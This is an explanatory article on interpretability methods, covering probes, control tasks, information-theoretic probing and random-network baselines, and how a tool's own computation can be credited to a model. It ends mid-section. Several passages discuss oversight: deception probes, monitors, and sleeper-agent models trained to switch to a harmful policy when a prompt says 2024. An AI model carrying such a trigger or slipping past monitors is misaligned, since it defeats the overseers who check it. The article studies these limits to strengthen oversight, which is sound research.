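# Telling a Model's Own Computation from Computation Supplied by the Interpretability Tool

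## How can a tool do the computing that it credits to the model?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and how their internal processing leads to their outputs. Developers train these networks instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can read the code to find out why a model gave a certain answer. Researchers therefore build tools that take in a model's internal numbers and report what the model represents, has worked out or intends. People who oversee AI systems want these reports because outputs alone may not reveal deception or hidden knowledge.

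Most of these tools are trained, and some are large AI models. A tool's report can therefore be correct even though the tool, not the model, did the computing. Suppose a tool reports that a model has identified which country a city is in. The model may only have passed along the city's name, and the tool may have supplied the country. This error is misattribution, which means crediting the target model (the model under study) with computation or knowledge that came from the tool, the input text or the labels in the tool's training data.

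### Layers and activations

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights. The activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer produces while the network processes an input, so they change with the input.

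The language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. In every layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a feedforward block then transforms the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

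h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that the attention modules and feedforward blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the input's embedding. Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it, so h_0 is still one of the terms in the state at a deep layer, unless an earlier layer has cancelled it. A tool that reads a deep layer may therefore be reading the input.

### Six kinds of tool

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of units between the activations and the prediction. An alignment map is a learned function that matches parts of a network's state to the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as the carried digit in addition. Researchers test the match with interchange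 interventions, in which they replace part of the state on one input with its value from another input and check whether the output changes the way the algorithm's output would. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. A person or a language model then describes each latent based on the texts that activate it.

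A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words or answers questions about them. A monitor is a trained classifier or language model that checks a model's activations, written reasoning or actions for signs of specified behaviour, such as deception. An auditing agent is an AI system that uses tools to investigate a target model and reports what it finds.

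All six involve learned parameters that are not part of the target model, but the number varies widely. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight for each number in the state, plus a bias. The verbalizers that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* had about eight billion parameters, which also encoded whatever the verbalizers had learned from their own training text.

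### Encoded, computed and used

According to *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which probes models that control robots, claims that a network "represents" something range from the weak claim that a correlated signal can be extracted to the strong claim that editing the signal steers the model. Three terms help distinguish these claims. A property is encoded if it can be recovered from the activations, computed if the model derived it rather than just copying it from the input, and used if it affects the model's output.

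A model can encode a property without having computed it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) added an irrelevant sentence containing a colour word to arithmetic word problems and examined the model's state at the last token before the answer. A probe that compared prompts differing only in that word identified the colour with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. The model had carried a trace of the word forward, as it did with every other token that Merin varied, although the colour played no part in the arithmetic.

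A tool can also find a computed property in a place where the model doesn't use it. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its country. The model has to work out the country without writing it down. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards. Yet when Merin replaced the entire state at that token with the state from another prompt, the answer did not change. A targeted replacement at the earlier city token did change the answer, because the model used the country there. Probe accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference, since it is high at both tokens.

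A similar gap appears with a published deception probe for the model Qwen3-8B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that mattered to the probe but, by a separate measure, had little influence on the model's output. Removing these features left the output unchanged in all three of the paper's worked examples. This is a small sample, but it fits what Barez and colleagues describe as "leftover" information, which later layers never use.

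A model can also use a value that it did not compute, as when it copies a digit from the question into its answer.

### The input-recovery argument

How a tool can be right about a computation that the model never performed follows from a short argument.

1. Call the input x and the activations of some layer h. Suppose that the layer keeps different inputs apart, so that no two inputs produce the same h. Then there is a function r that recovers the input: r(h) = x.
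2. Take any property c(x) that some procedure can compute from the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a number in it is prime.
3. A reader of the layer that first applies r and then c outputs c(r(h)) = c(x). It is right on every input.
4. The model's only contribution was to keep the inputs apart. A layer that passed x along unchanged would have served just as well.

A powerful enough reader can succeed whether or not the model computed the property. It does not need the whole input. For example, it can identify a city's country from a recognisable trace of the city's name.

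*Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares a model to a camera. One can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise them.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first step almost always holds for real language models. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final states depends smoothly on the model's weights, and it is zero only on a set of weights so small that random initialisation has zero probability of landing in it. Training by gradient descent does not lead into that set either. The paper also compares the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and finds no two alike in any of the models or layers tested. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

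The same paper also gives an algorithm that recovers prompts in practice. For each token in turn, it tries candidates until the model's state matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token exactly from a layer of GPT-2 Small, a small early language model, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the states at all token positions and the model itself to run the candidates through, which is far more than a probe has. A unique answer may exist and still take a lot of compute to find, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also stresses.

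In Merin's results, a standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, often could not read even a digit that the model had copied from the question. The best score in any of four models was 0.52 after about 45,000 training questions, although comparing near-identical prompts showed that the digit was there. The argument establishes what a strong enough reader could do, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given tool is such a reader. The argument applies most to verbalizers and other large tools, and least to linear probes.

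*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) made an older version of this argument in terms of information. It considered BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a sequence of vectors. If that mapping is one-to-one, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. On this view, it is hard to see what anyone could learn from probing the vectors for syntax.

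*Conditional probing* (2021) replied that the amount of information doesn't matter, because a representation can do useful work by making information easier to extract. A limited probe can then succeed where it would have failed on the raw input. This seems right, and it preserves the idea that models compute things a probe can find. But how easy information is to extract depends on what the probe can do, so every claim of this kind depends on keeping the probe weak.

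### Two bits and their exclusive-or

A small example shows how the strength of the reader changes the result. Suppose a model's state consists of two bits, a and b, which the model has copied from its input. The tool looks for their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1.

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers 1 if the result is above zero. It is right on (0, 0) only if c is zero or less, and right on (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if w₁ + c and w₂ + c are both above zero. Adding these two sums gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and because c is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + c is also above zero. The probe therefore answers 1 on (1, 1), where the right answer is 0. So a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

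A nonlinear probe with two ReLU units in the middle gets all four. The weights below are those that Jurafsky and Martin give.

| a | b | Exclusive-or | Linear probe: is a + b − 0.5 above 0? | Unit 1: ReLU(a + b) | Unit 2: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Nonlinear probe: unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

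The second unit is active only when both bits are 1, which lets the probe correct the one case that the linear probe gets wrong. Because that unit is part of the probe, the probe did the computing, using two bits that the model had only copied.

If the model instead computes the exclusive-or and stores it in a separate unit, its state is (a, b, exclusive-or). A linear probe with weights 0, 0 and 1 and a bias of −0.5 then classifies all four cases correctly. The nonlinear probe also gets all four right, but it did so for the earlier model too, so its score doesn't distinguish the two models. The linear probe's score rises from three to four because the model now computes the exclusive-or.

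Even a linear probe can do some of the computing itself. If the third unit holds a times b instead, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, then a + b − 2ab equals the exclusive-or in all four cases. A linear probe would find the exclusive-or, although no unit in the model holds it. Large networks have many units that mix their inputs in this way, some of them by accident. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network with random, untrained weights that received a scrambled version of two numbers. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear readout recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

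A failed linear probe is also inconclusive. In the first version of the example, the state contained both bits, which are all that is needed to compute the exclusive-or. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The structure may have been present in a form that linear probes recover poorly.

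Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to prefer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some want the simplest probe possible, so that any success is due to the representation, while others want the most expressive one available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation. The two groups are partly answering different questions. Testing whether private data can be recovered from a model's internal state calls for the strongest probe available. A simple probe is a better starting point for finding out whether the model did the computing, although it will miss some of what the model computed.

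### Where a reported computation can come from

Suppose a user tells a model that Alice grew up in Lyon, and a tool attached to a middle layer reports "France". The word "France" could have come from at least five sources.

- The model's learned processing. In training, the target model acquired weights that link Lyon to France, and the layer holds the result. Only in this case is the report a finding about the model's own computation.
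- The input text. Perhaps an earlier sentence mentions Alice's French passport, and the tool picks up the trace of that word.
- The architecture. Attention and the running sum carry traces of tokens forward and mix them, whatever the weights are. Even with random weights, Lyon and Leeds leave different states behind, which is one reason why tools can return plausible findings from untrained networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents.
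- The tool's training labels. If someone trained a probe on activations with the right country attached to each, the probe only has to tell the cities apart, and the labels supply the countries. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way.
- The tool's prior knowledge. A verbalizer, a monitor or an auditing agent is often a language model that learned long ago where Lyon is, and Li and colleagues found that verbalizers often answered from such knowledge of their own.

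In practice these sources mix. The architecture may carry forward a distinctive trace of the city's name, and the labels may supply the link from that trace to the country. The most likely source depends on the tool. A probe starts with no knowledge of the world, so anything it adds most likely comes from its labels. With a sparse autoencoder, prior knowledge can enter when a language model writes the description of a latent. A verbalizer that is a copy of the target model is perhaps the hardest case, because both models will associate Lyon with France and the answer could come from either.

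The same doubt applies to alignment maps, even though researchers test them by intervening on the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that nonlinear maps passed more than 80% of interchange interventions in models with random weights.

### Two costs for oversight

The first danger is blaming a model for knowledge or intent that it lacks. Suppose a model summarises the court file of a fraud trial. Its activations carry the defendant's lies, and a monitor that detects lies raises an alarm. A developer who attributes the deception to the model may retrain or withdraw it needlessly, or spend weeks looking for a hidden motive. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend targeted interventions, which change the suspect part of the state, to test whether a probe for deceptive reasoning has raised a false alarm.

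The second problem is harder to notice because the tool can still get good test results. Researchers usually test a tool on cases where they know the right answer, and that answer often follows from the input text. A tool that recovers the text and computes the answer itself will do well on such a test. But it will fail when the model has information or a plan that the tool could not infer from the text, which is the situation that makes people want to look inside a model.

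Researchers have trained models called sleeper agents, for example, to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to switch to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. A tool that recovers the prompt's text from the activations will find a date and a harmless request. The link between 2024 and the harmful policy exists only in the model's weights, so the tool cannot infer it from the text, however capable it is.

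Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector for prompts that trigger harmful behaviour in a model. They took the model's activations for a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the average difference as the detector. They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build it. The detector scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably it ranks triggered prompts above ordinary ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The high score therefore need not mean that the detector had found the model's own sense of danger. Barez and colleagues consider the result good enough for a safety filter, which only has to flag the right prompts, but not for a claim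 about what causes the model's behaviour.

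## How much of a probe's accuracy is the probe's own learning?

A probe can do well by memorising its training labels. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, most words nearly always take the same tag. A probe that can identify each word could therefore learn one tag per word, even if the model itself does not sort words into parts of speech.

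### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise by giving it a control task, a second task that it can solve only by memorising.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word from the 45 tags of the real task, with common tags coming up more often. "Cat" might get the tag for adverbs.
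3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word carries that word's random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations with the random tags, and test it on new sentences.
5. Subtract the result from the probe's accuracy on the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags exist only in the probe's labels, so the model cannot have learned them. The probe can learn them because each word always has the same tag, but it has to identify each word from the activations and memorize its tag separately. It can only guess the tag of a word that did not occur in its training sentences.

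Suppose that there are ten equally common tags, that two probes each tag 940 of 1,000 test words correctly, and that 900 of the test words also occurred in training. On the control task, a probe that has memorised the random tags of m test words should guess one in ten of the others correctly, for a total of m + (1,000 − m)/10.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the real task | 94.0% | 94.0% |
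| Test words whose random tag the probe has memorised | 200 | 850 |
| Correct on the control task | 200 + 80 = 280 | 850 + 15 = 865 |
| Accuracy on the control task | 28.0% | 86.5% |
| Selectivity | 66.0 points | 7.5 points |

Probe B could have reached most of its score by memorising an answer for each word. Probe A lacks the capacity to do this, so it probably relied on something that many words share, such as a direction in the activations along which nouns differ from verbs. Probe B may have found the same direction, since its low selectivity shows only that it could have memorised its answers. A selectivity of 66 points also doesn't mean that the model contributed 66 of the 94 points.

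### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings and two further layers that use the rest of the sentence. Besides part-of-speech tagging, they used dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "the bill", for example, "the" depends on "bill". For its control task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

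These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent. The nonlinear probes have one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe, but for pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
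| Dependency edges | Nonlinear | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. The linear probe also memorised a lot. In dependency prediction, the nonlinear probe did better on the random task than on the real one. This can happen because each word keeps the same random rule in every sentence, while the real answer depends on the sentence.

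Hewitt and Liang made the nonlinear tagging probe more selective by shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10. Selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, did not reliably increase selectivity.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a model seems to represent a property better. A linear probe tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe may have relied on it more there.

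### The case for the strongest probe

A year later, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that limiting a probe has no basis in information theory. They treated probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

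Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average loss, also in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, one should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes it.

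The data-processing inequality states that processing a sentence S cannot add information about its tags T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S) for any representation R computed from S. For BERT, the two sides are almost certainly equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much sentences reveal about their tags, which is a fact about language.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people learn words partly that way.

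Their alternative, a control function, changes the representation and leaves the labels alone. It replaces the vector for a word in its sentence with a vector c(R) that depends only on the word. The gain is the information that this step removes:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Fixed word vectors from fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits. BERT's gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. Across eleven languages, the estimated gain was positive in five and negative in six. For labelling dependencies, which needs more context, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages but never above about 12%.

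In theory the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. The negative results arose because the probes had limited training data and did not extract all the information. So even this experiment partly measured how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recognised this and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but did not attempt one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that the two kinds of control, on labels and on representations, are equivalent if the control is randomised.

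### Usable information

A definition of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues wanted had appeared a few months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible values of a property Y after seeing X, and the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve:

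H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over readers f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y given X)

The usable information is the improvement over readers that see nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible reader, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing the data can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted one, but a reader that cannot break the code can use only the decrypted version.

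This measure separates the two models in the exclusive-or example. Let the bits a and b be random, and let V be the linear readers that turn a weighted sum into a probability. If the model's state is only (a, b), the best linear reader gives a probability of one half in every case, because any weighted sum that improves the prediction in some of the four cases worsens it at least as much in the others. Its loss is one bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is zero. If the model also stores the exclusive-or, a linear reader can predict it with near certainty, and the usable information is one bit. Ordinary mutual information is one bit for both models, and so is usable information if V instead contains readers with two ReLU units.

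This largely settles the theoretical dispute, because the data-processing inequality holds only for readers without limits. But someone has to choose the limits. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) treats this choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a few examples will reveal it, and the remaining labels will take few bits to send.

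In the online version of the method, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain the probe on the larger set and continue until Bob has every label:

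L = t₁ log₂ K − (the sum of log₂ p over all later labels)

A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. In a variational version, the code includes the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe gives a longer code. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two middle layers of 1,000 units.

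| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to send. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate with the random tags, but all ten needed fewer bits for the real tags. A method that also pruned unneeded units left much smaller probes for the real tags. On the first contextual layer, the probe's last hidden layer kept 35 units for real tags and 260 for random ones.

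Description length thus makes the result less sensitive to the probe's size, but Alice and Bob still have to agree on what kind of probe to train.

### Scoring what the activations add

Conditional probing asks what the activations h add to a stated baseline B, such as the word embeddings. Researchers train one probe on B and h together and another on B with zeros in place of h:

conditional score = performance(B, h) − performance(B, 0)

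If the score is the reduction in loss, it estimates the usable information in h beyond what B provides:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Earlier work trained separate probes on h and on B and compared their scores. This can mislead when a layer has lost information that the baseline contains. Suppose a layer encodes whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but no longer encodes the tags of unambiguous words. A probe on this layer alone would do worse than one on the embeddings, even though the layer has computed something that the embeddings lack, which conditional probing would measure.

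The method also tested Hewitt and Liang's suggestion about ELMo. With separate probes, the first contextual layer held 0.20 bits more than the embeddings about a word's coarse part of speech, and the second held 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer's lead over the second fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Easier access to word identity therefore seems to explain about half of that lead. The code lengths also favour the first layer, so the ranking by selectivity was probably misleading here.

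In RoBERTa, a later transformer, separate probes suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings fades. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend across layers.

### General rules escape control tasks

A probe can add to its accuracy by memorising, but also by learning a general rule that combines several pieces of information. Selectivity does not detect the use of such a rule.

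Suppose that a model copies two whole numbers between 0 and 99 into its state and does nothing else with them. A linear probe has to decide whether their sum is at least 100. It can get all 10,000 pairs right by computing a + b − 99.5 and checking whether the result is above zero. A control task assigns each pair a random "yes" or "no". The probe has only two weights and a bias to adjust, so it cannot fit 10,000 random labels and will score about 50%. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, close to the maximum for a balanced yes-or-no question, even though the probe did the addition.

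Description length does not expose the error either, because a simple rule has a short code. Conditional probing does if the baseline contains both numbers, because the probe can then apply its rule to the baseline and the activations add nothing. If the baseline contains only one of the numbers, conditional probing still attributes the sum to the activations. Merin uses a conditional probe with the inputs as its baseline and calls the baseline's accuracy the "copy ceiling".

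Hewitt and Liang's data contain a possible real case. Their nonlinear probe often labelled "Operations" in the company name "Cara Operations Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. They suspected that the probe had detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. Pimentel and colleagues instead concluded that a better probe would have made fewer such mistakes.

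Selectivity can also be low when the model has done the computing. Merin found that just before a model wrote down an intermediate result, a probe could read four random functions of the two input numbers as well as it could read the sum of those numbers, with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. A control task that gave each pair of numbers a random label would therefore have given a selectivity near zero, even though the model was about to write the result.

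Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". This is reasonable if "encodes" means that a simple probe can recover the property, but it would be wrong to conclude from high selectivity that the model computed it.

Two other 2026 papers rule out the possibility that the probe memorised its answers, but not that it learned a general rule. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains linear probes to read how often a character occurs in a word and argues that control tasks are unnecessary there, because no word appears in both the training and the test data. Separating the words does prevent the probe from relying on memorised counts. But if the activations indicate the letter at each position, a linear probe can itself count the r's in a word by adding up the indicators for r.

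*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that if a probe stays accurate over enough examples, the model's own weights must contain information about the labels. A probe whose weights can hold P bits cannot memorise many more than P random yes-or-no labels, so its accuracy should fall to chance as the number of examples grows. This argument assumes that the labels are random. When they follow a rule that the probe can apply to copied inputs, as in the addition example, the probe needs only a few weights to get every label right.

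### How researchers use these baselines now

Selectivity remains a standard measure. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track when two small language models acquire twelve properties during training. For properties of word pairs, such as how likely one word is to follow another, they assign the random labels to pairs, so that the control matches what a probe could memorise.

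The control has to fit the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore assigns one random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

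Other papers assign random labels in a way that no longer tests how much the probe can memorize. If every example gets its own random label and the test examples are new, no probe can beat chance, however much it can memorize. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses such a control and acknowledges that the control does not measure the probe's capacity. Between two stages of one model, selectivity rose by 26.70 points and plain accuracy by 26.71, so subtracting the control made almost no difference. The paper instead limits capacity by using linear probes.

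*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer and treats the probes' accuracy on these answers as a test of their capacity. But it scores the probes by cross-validation, which normally keeps the test questions out of the training set, so memorizing random answers would not help a probe on the test. In that case, the selectivity of more than 25 points for all five model variants shows only that the probes beat chance on the real answers.

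Held-out test data and control tasks catch different kinds of memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 nonlinear probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of them failed on the test data. The paper cites this as the problem control tasks were designed to detect, although the test data had already exposed it. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are for the harder case, where the same words recur in the test data and a probe that has memorised each word's label still does well.

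Some baselines also measure how well the property can be predicted from information that is already available. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends conditional probing by placing a probe's score between a floor, which is how well a chosen set of information predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. *Before the Choice* (2026) proposes standards of evidence for claims that language models represent future events, and its definition of such a claim includes a baseline that reconstructs the property from the input.

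Subtracting a baseline adds the baseline's own error to the result. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether models had seen benchmark questions in training, with a correction for surface differences between the two sets of questions being compared. When re-estimated on different random splits of the data, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the random-label results used to test significance. Including this variation raised the p-value of the study's only nominally significant finding from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

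## What does it mean if the tool finds the same thing in an untrained network?

Unlike a control task, which changes the labels, a random-model control changes the model. Researchers run the same analysis, with the same labels, on a network of the same design with some or all of its weights set at random. A fully random network has learned nothing about grammar, film reviews or geography. If a tool produces the same finding from it, the finding does not depend on anything the trained model learned.

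### The dead salmon

The best-known forerunner of this control comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each of the image's 8,064 voxels (small volumes), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels counted as significant, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

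With that threshold, 8,064 independent tests on pure noise should give about eight significant results. Standard corrections for the number of tests left no active voxels, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. Researchers often skipped these corrections. In a later journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests, but only 9 of 42 studies at one conference poster session had.

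*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment, but the analogy is only approximate. The salmon's active voxels were noise and would probably appear in different places in a second scan. A probe on a random network, however, often classifies new examples correctly, and still does when the weights are randomized again. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this success, because the activations do contain the information.

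### Early checks on saliency maps and sentence vectors

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a classifier's answer. The simplest kind, the gradient map, shows how much a small change in each pixel would change a class's score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained classifiers block by block, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each block. The gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

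Other methods were harder to judge by eye. Integrated gradients, which roughly multiplies the gradient by the input, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures very similar to those of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues explained the outlines for a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies one small filter across the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active, and this pattern differs between edges and uniform regions, so the image and the architecture produce an outline without any training.

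A method can fail this check without being faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to pick out that object. On these images, guided backpropagation gave accurate maps for the trained network, and they differed from its maps for a random network. If a photograph contains only one prominent object, the maps for both networks may highlight it, so a match is weak evidence against the method.

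In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues trained probes on vectors that represent whole sentences. One of the networks that produced these vectors was a recurrent network that read each sentence word by word in both directions. They tested it with random weights and after several kinds of training. Its inputs were always pretrained word vectors, so in the version with random weights, only the network above them was untrained. The table gives some of the probes' accuracies in per cent.

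| Property of the sentence | Average of the word vectors | Untrained network | Network trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Depth of the parse tree (8 classes) | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Whether an out-of-place word has replaced a noun or verb | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
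| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

For tense, neither network does much better than the plain average of the word vectors, because most verbs in a sentence share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one. The average loses word order, so it fails on swapped words. The untrained network does much better on these because it multiplies the word vectors by a random matrix as it reads, which leaves a trace of each word's position. Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain its score on out-of-place words, where position should not help, and suspected that other biases in the architecture contributed. The last row shows that training can also make a property harder to read.

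### How random units make the exclusive-or readable

Random networks do well partly because they preserve their input, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models. But this alone does not explain why a linear probe can read a property that is not linear in the input. Random nonlinear units can make such a property linearly readable, as the two-bit example shows.

A linear probe cannot read the exclusive-or from the two copied bits, because the four states are the corners of a square and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

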